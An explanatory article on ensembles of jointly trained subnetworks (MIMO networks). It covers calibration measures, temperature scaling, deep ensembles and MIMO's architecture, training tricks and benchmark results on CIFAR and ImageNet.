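# Ensembles of jointly trained subnetworks: calibrated uncertainty at close to the cost of one network

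## What is calibrated uncertainty, and why do ensembles often improve it?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task and combine their predictions, usually by averaging them. Ensembles of neural networks tend to be more accurate than a single network, and their predicted probabilities tend to be more trustworthy, but they require running several networks instead of one. Since around 2020, researchers have increasingly tried to avoid most of this extra computation by training several predictors together inside one network, so that a single pass yields all their predictions. Each predictor is a member of the ensemble, and M is the number of members. Much of the appeal of these methods depends on a claim about calibration, so the term needs an exact definition.

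### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of an image classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, here cat, and that probability is its confidence.

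This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that answers given with confidence 0.67 are right two times in three. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of its predictions at confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often. Calibration is different from accuracy. For example, a model that ignores the image and always outputs the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated, but it is nearly useless because it gives every image the same prediction.

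Worry about overconfidence in neural networks goes back largely to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared LeNet, an old five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and it also becomes more confident on test images that it gets wrong. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test images rose.

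Overconfidence is common but not universal. The models in *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) were slightly underconfident. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) also found underconfidence in networks trained with mixup, a popular technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. The effect of averaging on calibration depends on whether the networks start out over- or underconfident.

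### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number $n_j$ of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_j - \text{conf}_j\right|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 85 are correct, and another 100 at confidence 0.65, of which 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

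ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model's confidence in the bin with 85 correct answers had been 0.75 instead of 0.95, the gap would still be 0.10 and the ECE still 7.5%, but the model would be underconfident in that bin. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, shows the direction of the error.

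ECE also depends on the width of the bins. Take 100 predictions at confidence 0.95 with 85% accuracy and 100 at 0.65 with 75% accuracy. Separate bins give an ECE of 0.10. A single wide bin has average confidence 0.80 and accuracy 80%, so its ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that pooling predictions into bins can reduce the underlying calibration error but never increase it, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. Narrow bins can instead make the estimate too high, because each contains fewer predictions and is more affected by chance. Even with perfect calibration, the number of correct answers in a bin of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 will differ from the expected 80 by about three on average, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. For a squared version of ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that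 this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of predictions.

The effect of the number of bins on ECE varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2, a language model whose stated confidences cluster at a few values such as 95 and 100 out of 100. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), where the task is to label every pixel of an image, the ranking of methods was the same with 20 bins as with 50. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), however, the ranking of ensembles by a refined version of ECE changed with the number of bins and a cut-off for small probabilities. A small difference in ECE between two papers that binned differently therefore deserves little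 weight.

Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the true class. It is zero for a model that always gives the truth probability 1, and a confident mistake costs a lot: giving the truth 0.01 adds 4.6 for that example. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

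$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \left(p_k - [k = \text{true class}]\right)^2$$

(Some papers also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.) Both are proper scoring rules, meaning no stated probabilities score better in expectation than the true ones.

ECE lacks this property, so it can rank models differently from NLL. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes. Model A gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, so its confidence is 0.1, its accuracy is 10% and its ECE is zero. Model B is right 95% of the time but always has confidence 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine classes, so its ECE is 0.04. Model A has the better ECE, but its NLL is much worse, at 2.30 against 0.35 for model B. NLL depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between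 accuracy and log-likelihood across their models, so a low NLL alone does not establish that a model's confidence is right.

### Correcting confidence with one number

Temperature scaling corrects much miscalibration with little computation. It divides all the logits of a trained model by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Temperatures above 1 soften the probabilities, and those below 1 sharpen them. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of cat drops from 0.67 to 0.51. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the prediction is still cat and accuracy stays the same.

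The practitioner picks T by minimising NLL on held-out labelled data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that this loss is convex in 1/T, so almost any optimiser finds the best value. If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the fit pushes T towards zero and the model towards total certainty, a risk when that set is small. They also showed that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction.

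Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective. On the 110-layer ResNet, it cut ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, while a far more flexible correction with a full matrix of parameters overfitted the held-out data and gave an ECE of 25.49%. But a single temperature can only raise confidence on every prediction or lower it on every prediction. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that a model can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs and underconfident on familiar ones, and no single T can correct both. Their method for ensembles fits a second number, which increases or decreases the disagreement among members.

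NLL after temperature scaling goes by the name of calibrated NLL, and Ashukha and colleagues argue for comparing ensembles on that footing.

### Deep ensembles

The standard against which researchers measure cheaper designs is the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The recipe is short. Train M networks of the same design on the whole training set, each from its own random starting weights and with the data in its own random order, then average their probabilities:

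$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

The random start and the shuffling supplied enough variety. The older method of training each member on its own random resample of the data made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. Five networks reached 19.1% and 0.809, and ten reached 18.7% and 0.789. Five networks therefore gave nearly nine tenths of the NLL improvement that ten gave, which is encouraging when a small budget allows only a few members. The ensembles also handled unfamiliar inputs better. When networks trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, the averaged probabilities spread out more as networks were added, as they should for images that belong to none of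 the known classes.

Averaging the members' predicted probabilities gives an NLL no higher than the mean of their individual NLLs. Suppose two members give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399, while the averaged probability of 0.7 has an NLL of 0.357. The ensemble's NLL is lower because $-\ln p$ is convex, so its value at an average never exceeds the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). This holds on every image and for any number of members. It guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as the average member, but not as well as the best one. The better member here, at 0.105, still beats the ensemble, but averaging doesn't require knowing beforehand which member will be better.

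*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) derives that the gain in Brier score exactly equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. With two classes, the members above have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble scores 0.18, so the gain is 0.08. The variance of the values 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.04 for each class, which also sums to 0.08.

So the gain over the average member comes entirely from disagreement. Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, note that identical members gain nothing and that an ensemble is strong when its members fail on different examples, which is what this field means by diversity. But more disagreement can also make the ensemble worse. If the weaker member's probability in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the gain from averaging more than triples, from 0.042 to 0.144, but the averaged probability falls to 0.6 and the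 ensemble's NLL worsens from 0.357 to 0.511. Rame and Cord describe earlier attempts to force members to disagree as failing in this way, since all the members are supposed to predict the same target. The difficulty is to make members err on different images without making each of them err more.

### Averaging also lowers confidence

Calibration can get better or worse even when NLL and Brier scores improve. Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The members' confidences are 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.55 and 0.45, so the ensemble's confidence is only 0.55. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' average confidence, because no member gives the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives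 its own top class. The two confidences are equal when all members favour the same class, and otherwise the ensemble's is lower.

Ensembling also usually raises accuracy. If the members were overconfident, lower confidence and higher accuracy both narrow the gap between the two. If the members were already calibrated, the same changes make the ensemble underconfident. Wu and Gales state this as a small theorem. Suppose that each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the ensemble. Then the ensemble's accuracy equals its confidence, which is at most the members' average confidence, which equals their average accuracy. The ensemble is therefore no more accurate than its members are on average. It follows that if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be underconfident.

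Rahaman and Thiery reached the same conclusion with a different argument, for two classes. They scored overconfidence as a model's actual squared error minus the squared error it would have if its probabilities were right. The score is zero for a calibrated model and positive for an overconfident one. Averaging the members' probabilities always lowers this overconfidence score, by an amount that depends only on how far apart those probabilities are. For the members at 0.9 and 0.5, it drops by 0.08. The Brier score improves by the same amount, because both changes equal twice the variance of the two probabilities.

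Their experiment on CIFAR-100 shows both cases with the same networks:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of them | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging them cut ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. Scaling brought each network close to calibration, but averaging the scaled networks raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. ECE and NLL also conflict in the table, where a single scaled network has a lower ECE than the plain ensemble (2.1% against 5.9%) but a much worse NLL (1.07 against 0.782).

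The effect also appears in ensembles that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that the individual members were already well calibrated, and that the ensembles had worse ECE than almost all of them. Temperature scaling of the averaged forecasts removed most of the problem. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), however, averaging improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling did. These findings are compatible if the networks differed in how overconfident they were at the start, though the mechanics results also show that a fitted temperature does not always help.

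Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the result, as in the last row of the table. Scaling after averaging doesn't change the ensemble's predicted class, but scaling the members first can, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes, because it alters how much each member's prediction counts in the average.

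### Four kinds of cost

A deep ensemble of M networks is often said to cost M times as much as one network, but "cost" covers four quantities that can change independently. Parameters are the stored weights, which determine how much memory a model needs. Arithmetic operations are the multiplications and additions needed for one prediction. Latency is the time a prediction takes on a particular machine, and only measurement can establish it. Training compute is all the arithmetic used to produce the model.

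For a deep ensemble, the parameters, the operations and the training compute all grow M-fold, but latency may not. Four networks can run on four processors in about the time of one, while on a single busy processor they may take four times as long. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that the networks can train in parallel, which shortens the wait but leaves the training compute unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout, the main method they compare against in their experiments, keeps one set of weights and runs the network M times, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. It therefore needs fewer parameters and less training compute than an ensemble, but still M times the operations of a single network for every prediction. A network that gives M predictions in a single pass has to reduce the operations too, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already suggested investigating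 ensembles with shared parameters.

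## How can one network make several predictions in a single pass?

*Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, the multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network. It builds on earlier pruning work, which showed that one can delete 70–80% of a trained network's connections without hurting its predictions. If 20–30% of the connections are enough for one good predictor, an ordinary network should have room for three or four. A MIMO network trains these predictors at the same time in the same weights. Each predictor is a subnetwork made up of one input, one output and the part of the shared base network that connects them.

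### The architecture and its training

A MIMO network changes only the input and output layers of an ordinary classifier. For example, a MIMO network with M = 3 might classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

1. At the input, the network stacks three images along their colour channels. Each has three channels (red, green and blue), so the first layer receives nine channels instead of three. It produces as many output channels as before.
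2. The hidden layers are those of the original network. They process a single set of feature maps, to which all three images have contributed.
3. At the end, three output layers read the same list of features, and each turns it into ten class probabilities. The first output layer has to classify the first image, the second the second, and the third the third.

For each training example, the three images come independently from the training set, so a dog may share the network with a truck and a frog. The loss adds up the errors of the M outputs:

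$$L_M(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(y_m \mid x_1,\dots,x_M)\right] + R(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, the expectation runs over independent draws of the M labelled images, and R is the usual penalty on large weights. If the three outputs assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the true classes of their images, the example contributes 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223 = 1.02 to the loss. The formula conditions every prediction on all M images because the architecture allows each image to influence every output.

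Havasi and colleagues point out that this is also the loss of an ordinary network whose training examples are M-tuples of images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ordered triples, so the network almost never trains on the same triple twice.

To classify a new image, the network takes M copies of it and averages the M predictions. The whole procedure is short:

```
for each training step:
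    draw (x1, y1), ..., (xM, yM) independently
    p1, ..., pM = network(stack(x1, ..., xM))
    loss = -log p1[y1] - ... - log pM[yM] + R(weights)
    adjust the weights to reduce the loss

to classify a new image x:
    p1, ..., pM = network(stack(x, ..., x))
    return (p1 + ... + pM) / M
```

At test time the images in the stack are identical, which almost never happens in training. With M = 2, the two images match in about one of every 50,000 draws. The procedure can therefore work only if each output has become nearly insensitive to the other outputs' images.

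### Counting the extra weights

For CIFAR-10, Havasi and colleagues used a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times as many channels in most layers as the basic design. Its first layer has only 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each with nine weights per input channel, so going from three input channels to nine adds 6 × 16 × 9 = 864 weights. An output layer connects 640 features to ten classes and has one constant per class, which makes 640 × 10 + 10 = 6,410 parameters. Two extra output layers add 12,820, for a total of 13,684 added parameters.

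The paper reports a rise from 36.479 to 36.492 million parameters, which is less than 0.04%. The difference of 13,000 agrees with the count if the published totals were truncated to three decimals rather than rounded.

The amount of computation barely changes either. The first layer applies each of its weights at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so 864 extra weights add about 885,000 multiplications and as many additions. This total of about 1.8 million operations is consistent with the reported rise from 10.559 to 10.561 billion.

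These percentages are for a task with ten classes. On ImageNet, an extra output layer on a standard ResNet-50 connects 2,048 features to 1,000 classes and adds about 2.05 million parameters, or 8% of the network's roughly 25.6 million. The added arithmetic is still negligible.

### Stacking images amounts to adding them

Stacking sounds as if it keeps the images apart, but they stay apart only until the first layer has done its work. Ramé, Sun and Cord (2021), in *MixMo*, point out that the first layer of a MIMO network hides a sum. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum over all the channels in a small window, and a sum over six channels can be split into a sum over the first three and a sum over the last three. For two images,

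$$W * [x_1; x_2] = W_1 * x_1 + W_2 * x_2$$

where $[x_1; x_2]$ is the stack, ∗ is convolution, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the parts of the filter weights that act on the first and second image. A MIMO network therefore encodes each image with a small layer of its own and adds up the results. In the Wide ResNet, each of the 16 channels after the first layer holds such a sum.

The two encoders have to differ. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ were equal, swapping the two images would leave the sum unchanged, so nothing in it would indicate which image the first output layer should classify. Ramé and colleagues tested a similar case on CIFAR-100, using a variant of MIMO that pastes a patch of one encoded image into the other. The calibrated NLL was 0.563 with a separate encoder for each image and 0.687 with one shared encoder and a random assignment of images to outputs.

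At test time, both inputs are the same image x, so the first layer computes $W_1 * x + W_2 * x = (W_1 + W_2) * x$. Adding the encoder weights together after training would therefore give an ordinary one-image network with M output layers that makes exactly the same predictions. This is the architecture of the naive multi-head network that Havasi and colleagues use as a control, which has one input from the start. The two methods differ at test time only in the values of their weights, so any advantage of MIMO must come from how it was trained.

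### Why independent images push the outputs apart

In a naive multi-head network, every output layer receives the same features and is trained to predict the same label. For any given features, the loss of a softmax output layer is convex in that layer's weights, and adding a penalty on squared weights gives it a single minimum. Training therefore moves all M output layers towards the same minimum, whatever their initial weights. Havasi and colleagues found that the layers ended up making nearly identical predictions, so averaging them gains almost nothing.

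In a MIMO network, the second image carries no information about the label of the first, because the two draws are independent:

$$p(y_1 \mid x_1, x_2) = p(y_1 \mid x_1)$$

The best possible prediction for the first image does not depend on the second. A feature that responds to the second image is noise to the first output layer, because it varies between training examples without any relation to the first image's label. Putting weight on that feature tends to raise the loss, so training reduces the weight.

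The same holds with the images exchanged, which makes sharing features difficult. Sun, Ramé and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures*, explain that all the output layers read the same features, so a feature that served two of them would have to describe two unrelated images at once. Suppose a channel responds to fur in either image. When it is active, the fur could be in the first output layer's own image or in the other one. A channel that responds only to fur in the first image is more useful to the first output and useless to the second. Training therefore favours channels that serve one output each, and the random starting weights influence which channels serve which output. The subnetworks then resemble members of a deep ensemble, which also differ because they start from different random weights.

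This pressure is indirect. Sun and colleagues note that nothing in the training procedure explicitly requires the subnetworks to avoid sharing features, and they consider the resulting separation wasteful because any image classifier needs similar edge and texture detectors in its early layers. *Ex uno plures* (2021) criticizes the lack of an explicit constraint for a different reason. In its experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the Wide ResNet, even three subnetworks could significantly reduce accuracy. The paper hypothesizes that without such a constraint, a network becomes less able to treat the images as independent as their number grows.

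Limited capacity may be enough to explain this. If M subnetworks share no channels, each has 1/M of the channels in a layer. The weights between two layers connect every channel in the first to every channel in the second, so each subnetwork has only 1/M² of them, as Sun and colleagues note. That is a quarter of the weights with M = 2 and a ninth with M = 3. Three subnetworks would therefore use a third of the weights in total, and the other two thirds, which connect channels of different subnetworks, would have to be close to zero.

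This makes the original estimate of three or four subnetworks seem high. Pruning individual connections leaves a predictor with 20–30% of the weights, whereas three subnetworks with separate channels have only 11% each. By this comparison, an ordinary network has room for about two subnetworks, and three would need an unusually wide network, such as the Wide ResNet-28-10 on which Havasi and colleagues used M = 3.

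### Input repetition

On ImageNet, Havasi and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 lacked the capacity for even two independent subnetworks. Their remedy, input repetition, makes the subnetworks less independent. With M = 2, the first image comes from the training set as before. The second is a copy of the first with probability ρ, and otherwise a new random draw. Each input position still receives every training image equally often, so only the pairing changes.

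The resulting loss is a weighted average of two others:

$$L_\rho = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,L_{\text{same}}$$

The independent term is the ordinary MIMO loss. The other term is the loss of a naive multi-head network, because a stack of two identical images is equivalent to a single image with the encoder weights summed. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 therefore moves the method continuously from MIMO to naive multi-head.

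On repeated pairs, a channel that responds to fur in either image is useful to both outputs, because both images show the same animal. The subnetworks can then share features and need less capacity. Repeated pairs also resemble the test-time input, which consists of copies of one image. But subnetworks that share more features also make the same mistakes more often.

The ImageNet sweep over ρ shows both effects. At ρ = 0, capacity limited the accuracy of the ResNet-50. Accuracy improved as ρ rose and the subnetworks shared more features, but close to ρ = 1 the benefit of ensembling disappeared. Accuracy ranged from roughly 74% to 77%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.1% in the same paper, so a badly chosen ρ made MIMO less accurate than a single ordinary network. A version with twice as many filters was less sensitive to ρ, with accuracy from roughly 78% to 79%, as one would expect if the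 problem is limited capacity.

Havasi and colleagues chose ρ = 0.6 for their ImageNet results, so three in five training pairs are the same image twice. This makes the network closer to the naive multi-head design than to fully independent training. Ramé and colleagues object that input repetition drastically reduces diversity.

### Batch repetition

Each training step averages the gradients from a batch of a few hundred examples and updates the network's weights once. In a MIMO network, the gradient from an image depends partly on which other images are randomly combined with it in one input. Batch repetition reduces this noise by using each image b times in a batch, combined with different images each time.

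For M = 2, b = 2 and four images A, B, C and D, the batch could contain the pairs AC, AD, BD, BA, CA, CB, DB and DC. Each image comes first in two pairs and second in two others. The update for A as a first image therefore averages over two partners, C and D, and depends less on either.

Published accounts differ on how to repeat images within a batch. Havasi and colleagues describe enlarging the batch, so that 512 images repeated five times make 2,560 entries. Ramé and colleagues keep the batch size fixed, so each batch has fewer distinct images. They also divide the learning rate by b, the number of repetitions, and take b times as many steps. Either way, the network processes each image b times as often, and training takes about b times as much computation.

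Havasi and colleagues tested each value of b with 12 combinations of batch size, learning rate and ensemble size. They report that more repetition typically improved results slightly. They used b = 4 on CIFAR and b = 2 on ImageNet.

The open-source library yamle, which includes a MIMO implementation, handles both kinds of repetition in one short routine. The routine lists the index of each image in a batch b times and shuffles the list. It then copies the list once for each subnetwork and separately reshuffles a fraction 1 − ρ of each copy. The remaining fraction ρ stays in the same order in every copy, so all subnetworks receive the same image at those positions.

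### A one-dimensional example

Havasi and colleagues illustrate the method on a regression problem, predicting a number y from a single number x. The training set has 64 noisy points from a known curve, and the test set has 3,000. The network has two hidden layers of 32 and 128 units, and they vary M from 1 to 5.

Regression allows a split of the error that shows where the gain comes from. Let $\hat f_M$ be the averaged prediction of a network trained on one set of 64 points, and let $\bar f_M$ be the mean of such predictions over many possible training sets. The expected squared error on test points is then

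$$\mathcal{E}_M = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f_M(x) - y)^2\right]}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar f_M(x) - \hat f_M(x))^2\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over training sets, and variance measures how much the prediction depends on the particular 64 points and the random start. As M grew, the bias rose slightly because each member could use less of the network and fitted a little worse. The variance fell by more than the bias rose, so the test error fell.

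A standard formula explains why the members have to differ for this to happen. If each of M predictions has variance v, and every pair has correlation c, their average has variance

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

With three uncorrelated predictions the variance drops to a third, but it doesn't drop when c = 1, as in a naive multi-head network whose outputs all agree. The example favours MIMO because even a small network has capacity to spare when fitting a one-dimensional curve. Havasi and colleagues limit the claim to models with enough capacity for several good and diverse members.

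### Aggregated Learning, an earlier version of the idea

Networks with several inputs and several outputs existed before MIMO. In *Aggregated Learning*, Guo, Mao and colleagues (2018) trained a network with n parallel softmax layers on stacks of n random images. At test time, they repeated one image n times and averaged the n predictions. Soflaei, Guo and colleagues (2020) published an extended version under the same title. Havasi and colleagues thank Yongyi Mao, who worked on both papers, for bringing the 2020 paper to their attention.

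The reasoning behind Aggregated Learning came from the information bottleneck, not from ensembles. The information bottleneck is the principle that a good internal representation keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the input. The papers prove that finding such a representation is equivalent to a data compression problem. In compression, encoding several signals jointly generally works better than encoding them one at a time, so the papers propose classifying several images jointly.

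The 2020 version adds a second network, which estimates how much information the representation retains about the images, and training penalises that amount. Havasi and colleagues name the absence of this regularizing network as the difference between MIMO and Aggregated Learning. But the 2018 version had no such network either, and Soflaei and colleagues also report results with the penalty switched off. Their error rates for a ResNet-18, in percent, were:

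| Images per stack | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-100, no penalty | CIFAR-100, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.08 | 4.92 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 4.89 | 4.73 | 23.03 | 22.94 |
| 4 | 4.84 | 4.69 | 22.49 | 22.32 |

On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowers the error by about 0.15 points whether the network receives one image or four, so its effect seems separate from that of stacking. On CIFAR-100 nearly all of the gain comes from stacking. Without the penalty, the network is very close to a MIMO network, except that Soflaei and colleagues made the last hidden layer n times wider.

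The size of the gain is less certain. In the 2018 paper, stacks of eight images cut the CIFAR-100 error of a ResNet-18 from 25.6% to 23.7%. Two years later, the single-image ResNet-18 in the table also reached 23.7%. The table shows four images doing better than two, whereas *Ex uno plures* found that three could hurt a ResNet-18. The wider last layer may account for part of that disagreement, but the 2018 network gained from eight images without one.

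More fundamentally, Aggregated Learning is designed to learn joint features, which combine information from several images, while MIMO is designed to learn separate features for each image. As evidence for joint features, Guo, Mao and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of handwritten sevens and eights and showed that its last hidden layer responded differently to the same digit when the other digit in the pair changed. This result fits either account, because the last hidden layer of a network with fully separate subnetworks would also change, through the channels for the other digit.

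In a more informative test, they filled the other places in the stack with random training images or other test images instead of repeating the test image, and averaged over several such stacks. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases. If the predictions had depended heavily on combinations of images, the choice of the other images should have affected accuracy more.

Both papers report only the classifier's accuracy and include no measurements of calibration or of the diversity of the n predictions. By contrast, Havasi and colleagues treated the outputs as members of an ensemble and tested whether the averaged probabilities were well calibrated.

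## What did the original experiments find for accuracy, calibration and shifted data?

Havasi and colleagues tested MIMO on three image datasets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they used a Wide ResNet-28-10 with M = 3 and independent inputs. For ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 with M = 2 and an input repetition of ρ = 0.6.

The choice of M = 3 for CIFAR came from a sweep over M. As M grew, the individual subnetworks slowly got worse, but their averaged prediction was best between M = 2 and M = 4. Accuracy peaked at a smaller M than log-likelihood did, and M = 3 did well on both.

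The main comparisons were with these networks:

- An ordinary network, with one input and one output.
- A naive multi-head network, whose three output layers make nearly identical predictions. Any gain it shows over the ordinary network can't come from diversity.
- TreeNet, an older design in which the members share the early layers but each has its own copy of the later ones. One prediction takes about 1.5 times the computation of an ordinary forward pass.
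- A deep ensemble of four ordinary networks, which needs four passes.

The columns headed "corrupted" give results on test images that the researchers had degraded with blur, noise, frost and similar effects.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.159 | 0.023 | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| | Naive multi-head | 95.9% | 0.161 | 0.022 | 76.6% | 0.144 |
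| | MIMO | 96.4% | 0.123 | 0.010 | 76.6% | 0.112 |
| | TreeNet | 95.9% | 0.158 | 0.018 | 75.5% | 0.137 |
| | Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 0.114 | 0.010 | 77.9% | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.086 | 51.4% | 0.239 |
| | Naive multi-head | 79.5% | 0.834 | 0.048 | 52.1% | 0.156 |
| | MIMO | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.022 | 53.7% | 0.129 |
| | TreeNet | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.047 | 53.5% | 0.176 |
| | Deep ensemble | 82.7% | 0.666 | 0.021 | 54.1% | 0.138 |
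| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.943 | 0.039 | 40.5% | 0.105 |
| | Naive multi-head | 76.6% | 0.929 | 0.043 | 40.6% | 0.122 |
| | MIMO | 77.5% | 0.887 | 0.037 | 43.3% | 0.106 |
| | TreeNet | 78.1% | 0.852 | 0.017 | 42.4% | 0.073 |
| | Deep ensemble | 77.5% | 0.877 | 0.031 | 42.1% | 0.051 |

### Results on ordinary test images

MIMO had better accuracy and NLL than the ordinary network on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 its NLL was 0.690 against 0.875, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the true class was 0.50 instead of 0.42. On ImageNet the difference in this mean was smaller, 0.41 against 0.39. The deep ensemble had slightly better NLL than MIMO, but MIMO achieved 80% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 89% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet, using one forward pass instead of four.

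The benchmark tables have no error bars, but the size of the test sets gives a rough idea of the noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. MIMO's gain of 0.4 points there is only about twice that. Its gains of 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points on ImageNet are several times their standard errors. These standard errors account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

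Calibration improved much less evenly. ECE fell from 0.023 to 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.086 to 0.022 on CIFAR-100. Both results are about as good as the deep ensemble's. On ImageNet, ECE fell only from 0.039 to 0.037.

Even that small drop is doubtful. In an appendix, Havasi and colleagues list the ordinary ResNet-50 again, with almost the same accuracy (76.2%) and NLL (0.939) but an ECE of 0.032, which is lower than MIMO's 0.037. The two ECE values for the ordinary network differ by 0.007, more than three times the improvement in the main table. The abstract reports a significant improvement in "negative log-likelihood, accuracy, and calibration error" on all three datasets, but the paper's ImageNet results support this only for NLL and accuracy.

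Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Havasi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with twice as many filters. In these wide networks, MIMO lowered NLL from 0.938 to 0.843, a larger gain than at normal width, and ECE from 0.072 to 0.061. So the extra capacity did help the subnetworks. But widening had made the ordinary network's calibration much worse, and wide MIMO still had a higher ECE than an ordinary ResNet-50 of normal width.

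A test on CIFAR also suggests that MIMO's performance depends on network capacity. Havasi and colleagues gradually increased the penalty on large weights, which restricts what a network can fit. MIMO's performance fell faster than the ordinary network's, and the decline was faster with more subnetworks.

### What the control networks reveal

On CIFAR-100, the naive multi-head network had an ECE of 0.048, against 0.086 for the ordinary network. That is nearly 60% of MIMO's improvement, even though the naive network's members hardly disagree. A network with dropout reached 0.050, although Havasi and colleagues ran it only once per image and so had no predictions to average. Evidently ECE on this benchmark can fall substantially without ensembling.

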